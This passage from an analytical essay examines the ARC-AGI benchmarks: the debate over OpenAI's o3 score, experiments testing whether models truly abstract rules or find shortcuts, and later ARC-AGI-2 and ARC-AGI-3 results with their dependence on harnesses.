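The second setting used about 172 times as much computation and added 12 points on the semi-private set, or roughly 1.6 points per doubling. Most of the score therefore came from the first few attempts, which weakens the idea that o3 succeeded through mass sampling. But each attempt averaged about 55,000 tokens and may itself have involved a lot of search. ARC Prize later put the cost of the cheaper setting at about $26 per task, compared with roughly $5 to pay a person.

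OpenAI said it had trained this version of o3 on 300 tasks, 75% of the public training set. Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, objected that viewers of the announcement could easily have thought the model was attempting the puzzles without preparation, as a person would. He also complained that nobody had tested o3 without this training, so nobody could tell how much of the score depended on it. According to Marcus, Chollet publicly agreed that this comparison should have been made, and ARC Prize's own report notes that it was missing.

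Defenders could answer that the training set exists to be used. A commenter on *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* quotes the organisers' guide, which describes the set as "like a tutorial level" that introduces the core knowledge behind the puzzles. Marcus accepts that the test was legitimate under its own rules but objects to the impression it gave. He quotes Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that a model approaching general intelligence would not need special training for a particular test. Using the training set was fair, but it makes the score less informative about how o3 handles an unfamiliar kind of problem. If 300 tasks were all the practice o3 had, that was still far less than the leading contest entries received.

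Marcus also relayed a complaint that the published graphs exaggerated o3's advance by leaving out the MIT group's results. The graphs did omit those results, but the advance was still large. Even in its cheaper setting, o3 beat the joint system of the MIT group and Li's team by 20 points on the public set and 28 on the semi-private set.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize could not reproduce the December score. At its highest setting, the model answered fewer than half the tasks before the testing budget ran out, and the best stable result from the new models was 56%. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, took this as a reason to distrust the original announcement. But OpenAI had confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was a different version from the one tested in December, so the lower score does not show that the December result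 was wrong, although outsiders could not check it.

Marcus's broadest objection was that o3 might do well only in certain fields. The announcement covered mathematics, programming and puzzles, where problems are predictable enough for a developer to generate many practice examples in advance. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, Marcus saw no evidence that o3 would work reliably on open-ended problems. He connected this to an argument he had been making for 26 years, that neural networks generalise better to cases like their training data than to cases unlike it.

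Later results in mathematics count against a strict version of this forecast. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. No developer could have trained a model on solutions that did not yet exist. But in mathematics, developers can still generate practice problems and check answers automatically, so these results leave Marcus's doubt about open-ended work largely untested.

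### Chollet's position between the camps

Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" but denied that it was artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the ARC Prize report, he compared an ordinary language model to a store of small programs. A prompt retrieves one of them and runs it, which works for familiar tasks but not for new ones that require combining several programs. He thought o3 could combine programs by searching through possible chains of reasoning. As evidence that it was not AGI, he pointed out that it still failed some very easy tasks. Even in its expensive setting, it left about 9% of the public evaluation tasks unsolved.

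The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a further comment from January, in which Chollet wrote that passing the benchmark shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but gives little indication of how close a system is to human intelligence.

He had already raised these reservations in June, when he told Patel that if a language model reached 80%, one would have to look at how it got there, because training on millions of similar puzzles would still be memorisation. He wanted to see a high score from a model whose training did not try to anticipate the test. By that standard, he praised o3 too early, because it had trained on 300 of the benchmark's own puzzles and nobody knew how much they had helped.

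Chollet's explanation of how o3 works was a guess, as he said himself. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought that o3 might be a single language model producing text in the usual way, with no separate search procedure. If Lambert was right, o3 is stronger evidence of what deep learning can do alone than Chollet's account suggests.

### "Language models can do this" and "no new ideas are needed"

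The replies so far support the claim that systems built on language models can solve many of these puzzles. None of the defenders discussed here quite makes the much stronger claim that existing methods need no new ideas, only more data and computation.

Greenblatt predicted that the benchmark would be one of many that "just gets solved by scale", but he assumed suitable tools and prompting, and he attributed his own result to both scale and six days of work on the method. He also thought it plausible that language models with suitable tools, trained with 100 to 10 billion times as much effective computation, could massively accelerate research and development.

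Patel said his most optimistic friends agreed that scaling was not enough. They expected to add deliberate reasoning and more computation at test time, which they thought would be relatively straightforward. Chollet replied that this was the hard part: "It is everything." Patel said he was partly playing devil's advocate and had found the optimists' explanations for the models' poor scores "somewhat contrived". Cole and Osman are fully committed to deep learning, but running the optimiser during the test was a new idea for these puzzles.

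The disagreement is mostly about how difficult the missing ideas are. o3 arrived only six months after the interview, as the optimists would have expected. Chollet drew the opposite lesson, writing in the ARC Prize report that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced o3's results. This is true in practice, but it understates what extra computation could do. Greenblatt's sampling and prompting had raised GPT-4o's semi-private score more than eightfold, though he estimated that even 70% on the public tasks was far out of reach.

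Critics and defenders also dispute what counts as a new idea. A commenter on Greenblatt's post quoted Chollet as saying that a language model combined with a code interpreter is "neurosymbolic", meaning that it mixes neural networks with explicit rules, as he had long recommended. Another commenter replied that if any use of Python qualifies, it means little to say that neurosymbolic methods are necessary. MindsAI and the ARChitects are a better test of whether they are necessary, because their models predicted the grids without writing or running a program for each puzzle. Their scores show that about half of the private set could be solved without explicit programs.

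Greenblatt's view of general intelligence is closer to the critics' than his result might suggest. He warns in his post that enough effort could greatly improve scores on the benchmark in ways that "might not transfer" to more realistic tasks. A reader suggested that training GPT-4o specially for the puzzles would be a case of Goodhart's law. Someone, probably Greenblatt, agreed in a reply that solving the benchmark this way "wouldn't indicate general intelligence".

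## Experiments that test whether the models abstract

Much of this dispute is about what a system was trained on beforehand, which cannot be determined from a contest score. To address this, the AI researcher Simon Ouellette retrained a 2024 contest method from scratch on a known list of puzzles. Two later studies used ConceptARC, the benchmark of easy tasks grouped by concept, to examine how models reach their answers. They tested reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 (and two small models trained from scratch), so they provide only indirect evidence about the 2024 entries.

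### New combinations of known operations

Ouellette built 14 training tasks from a few operations: flipping the grid, turning every coloured cell green, and shifting the picture by one row or column. Seven test tasks use the same operations in new ways, such as shifting the picture right and then recolouring it.

The contest method was Omni-ARC, Guillermo Barbadillo's second-place entry, which predicts the answer grid directly and uses test-time training. Ouellette discarded the pretrained weights of its language model, trained the model on 800,000 grid pairs that followed the 14 rules, and removed augmentations that could turn a training task into a test task. He compared it with his own program-synthesis system, GridCoder2, in which a neural network proposes one program step, the system runs it, and the network uses the result to propose the next. The system searches over these steps until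 it finds a program that produces the required output. Each system had three minutes per puzzle and attempted ten versions of each test task.

| System | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GridCoder2 | 80% |
| GridCoder2's network without the search | 10% |
| Omni-ARC from scratch, without helpful augmentations | 10% |
| Omni-ARC from scratch, with all augmentations | 36% |
| Omni-ARC pretrained, with all augmentations but no test-time training | 50% |
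| Omni-ARC pretrained, with all augmentations and test-time training | 90% |

One test task requires shifting the picture left, while the training tasks shift it only right, up or down. When trained from scratch, Omni-ARC solved none of the task's ten versions without the augmentations and nine with them. Flipping both the input and the output of a "shift right" puzzle produces a "shift left" puzzle, so the model trained with augmentations had already practised the supposedly new task. The leading contest entries also trained on flipped and rotated puzzles, so some hidden tasks may have been just flipped or rotated versions of tasks they had practised.

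Ouellette concludes that test-time training mainly brings out knowledge the model already has. He found no substantial evidence that it lets the model learn a novel task. The rise from 50% to 90% is consistent with this conclusion, because the pretrained model may have already learned the operations but failed to use them when it answered directly.

One task, which requires turning the coloured cells green and shifting them diagonally, fits this explanation less well. The pretrained model solved none of its ten versions without test-time training and nine with it. Flips can't explain the improvement, because no training task combines recolouring with a shift, and flipping a task doesn't add an operation. Pretraining may have included the combination, but Ouellette suggests only that it included similar simple operations. If the model had learned the operations separately, test-time training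 helped it combine them from three demonstrations, which would be a small case of compositional generalization. Ten versions of one task are not enough to establish that this happened.

The 10% score is also weaker evidence than it looks. A network trained on only 14 rules can do well in training by recognising which one applies, without learning to infer rules. Contest entries trained on at least hundreds of different tasks. Omni-ARC trained on four times as many examples as GridCoder2, which Ouellette argues made the comparison, if anything, unfair to GridCoder2, but more examples of the same 14 rules add little variety. GridCoder2 also trained on correct programs broken into steps, in a programming language Ouellette had designed for these puzzles, while Omni-ARC trained only on grids and had to learn the operations from them. Ouellette tried several settings for Omni-ARC's test-time training,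 but he knew his own system better.

GridCoder2's 80% isn't clear evidence of abstraction either. Its network alone scored 10%, so most of its success came from search, and Mitchell had argued that a system good at abstraction needs less search. In one puzzle that required a flip and a shift right, GridCoder2 skipped clearing the left-hand column because it was already empty. Ouellette counts this as an innovation, but the shortened program would fail on a grid with something in that column. The system is also still very limited on real puzzles. Its programming language could express solutions to at most 18 of the 1,000 training tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor benchmark, and it solved 15 of them.

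### Right answers from unintended rules

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, such as a test score, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. To compare the two, Beger and colleagues gave three reasoning models all 480 ConceptARC test puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer grid. They classified each of these rules, and the rules people had written in the original ConceptARC study, as intended, unintended or incorrect. The results below are for a single attempt. The models could run Python code, and the people worked from pictures.

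| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct text answers with unintended or incorrect rules | Correct grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People got 73% of the grids right, slightly fewer than o3 did with text input, but only about 7% of their correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

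One of the unintended rules came from a task that asks which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom of the stack. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This works when the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one and leave gaps in it. The rule would also have given the right answer on the task's other test inputs, so those would not have exposed the shortcut. But it could fail if a thin outline were on top of a solid block.

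The difference between 27% and 7% is less certain than it looks. The original study collected no rules for wrong answers, and about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. The people also never saw the grids as numbers, and might have taken similar shortcuts if they had. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the text version proves humanlike abstraction, and that their evidence against it doesn't depend on the human figure.

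The ratings are fairly reliable. Four people independently classified 192 of the rules, and any two agreed about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70. A model's stated rule may not be how it found its answer, but the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases examined. The models were less consistent across attempts. Each model attempted 48 puzzles three times, and its rule fell into the same category every time on only a little over half of them, though the overall proportions stayed stable.

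When the puzzles were shown as images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but the correct grid for only 29%. It misread the image in about half of its answers, for example by getting the size of the grid wrong. Without Python, its accuracy was under 6%.

Beger and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on the original benchmark, replacing the digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&". On the public evaluation sets, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from about 79% to 65% for ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 15% for ARC-AGI-2. The choice of symbol doesn't affect the rule, so the researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the usual digits. Another possible explanation is that the model reads rows of punctuation less accurately.

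This method would be hard to apply to the two highest-scoring entries of 2024, MindsAI and the ARChitects, because they produced only grids. It could be used to check the programs that GPT-4o wrote for Greenblatt.

### Ten tests of the same rule

A model that has found the right rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each ConceptARC concept, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs. They tested only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 63.5%. It solved at least one test input in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%.

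This criterion is strict, because a model that always knew the rule but drew one grid in ten wrong would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. Some failures may therefore be errors in drawing the grid rather than in finding the rule. Scores also varied a lot between concepts. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% on tasks about the centre of something, but 36% on "same and different" and 33% on counting.

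Mondorf and colleagues then recorded each model's internal activity as a list of numbers after it had read a task's demonstrations, and treated this list as the model's representation of the task. They measured how often two tasks with the same label had more similar representations than two tasks with different labels, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where the effect was strongest, the figure was 73.4% for tasks that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64.5% for tasks that shared a ConceptARC concept. When they compared only tasks with visually similar grids, the figure for operations fell only slightly, to 71.6%, so the visual features they measured do not fully explain the effect.

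The paper interprets this grouping as a sign that models form stable abstractions of operations. Such abstractions would be useful building blocks for compositional generalization, but they differ from the humanlike concepts that interest Mitchell. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, since nobody has shown that the model uses this grouping when it answers.

The researchers trained VARC, a small model, from scratch on the demonstrations of the 1,600 tasks. VARC grouped tasks by operation more strongly than Qwen3.5-27B, at 86.2%, but solved only 17.6% of the test inputs. This result suggests caution, because a model can evidently group tasks by operation without being able to carry the operations out. With 24 demonstrations per task instead of three, VARC's accuracy rose to 77.4%, higher than that of any reasoning model in the study. VARC could learn most of the rules,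 but it needed far more examples than the puzzles normally provide.

### ARC-AGI-2: longer rules and harder puzzles

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, emphasizes combining operations more. Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* that its grids are larger on average and its tasks require several rules in sequence. Each evaluation task was solved by at least two people within two attempts.

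The 2024 methods did much worse on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* gives private-set scores of 16.5% for the ARChitects, who had switched to a different kind of language model, 12.6% for MindsAI and 6.5% for Barbadillo. The winner, NVARC, reached 24.0% by adding a large amount of synthetic training data to the ARChitects' 2024 system. One would expect this drop if the earlier scores depended on familiar, single-step rules, but it does not prove that they did, because people also find ARC-AGI-2 harder.

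The system built by Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues shows how much puzzle-specific work these scores took. They trained a small model on more than 2.3 million synthetic puzzles and retrained it on each test task. They generated about 180 candidate answers per task, ranked them with a method inspired by the ARChitects, and used hand-written filters to remove implausible grids. The system scored 27% on the semi-private set. Teaching the model to read grids in different orders, such as a zigzag, contributed about five of those points.

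A small, cheaply trained model shows a similar drop. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained it from scratch on the puzzles themselves, including the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks. It scored 44% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 but 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* used a program search guided by hand-built pattern detectors, with no neural network. It solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. That is close to MindsAI's score on the private set, although the two sets may differ in difficulty. A score in this range is therefore weak evidence that a neural network has learned to abstract.

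By late 2026 the best scores were far higher. ARC Prize lists 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November, and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are more impressive than those of the contest entries because the models are general-purpose rather than puzzle solvers. But their training data may have included many similar puzzles, and the test with replaced digits suggests that at least one earlier model was already familiar with the format.

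Small offline systems caught up too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set in that year's contest. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Yi-Chia Chen as the winner of the first Grand Prize. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for the year's progress, so part of the 2024 approach may still have been in use, but this description is too general to show how much.

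### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees a coloured grid and a set of permitted actions, but no rules or goal. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number that people needed on their first try. To score 100%, a system must finish every level at least as efficiently as those people did.

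In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but at first only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Limited memory was part of the reason. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as a game went on. A model that forgets why it made its last move will do badly even if it is good at abstraction.

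The software that connects a model to the game, its harness, continued to matter with newer models:

| Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Developer's own setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The GPT-6 figures come from Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The others come from Faisal, who reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard result, 81.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the 62.7% run at $26,000. ARC Prize's standard harness already lets a model keep notes of its choice. According to Faisal, OpenAI's setup for GPT-6.2 also carries the model's reasoning over from one move to the next. Carrying reasoning over is a general memory aid that gives the model no information about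 any particular game, so it is not a good reason to dismiss the higher scores.

Zeng and colleagues' harness gives a model much more help. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 reached 95% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13% without it. The team reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflates the 95% figure somewhat. The model still had to work out each game's rules, but people had supplied the method.
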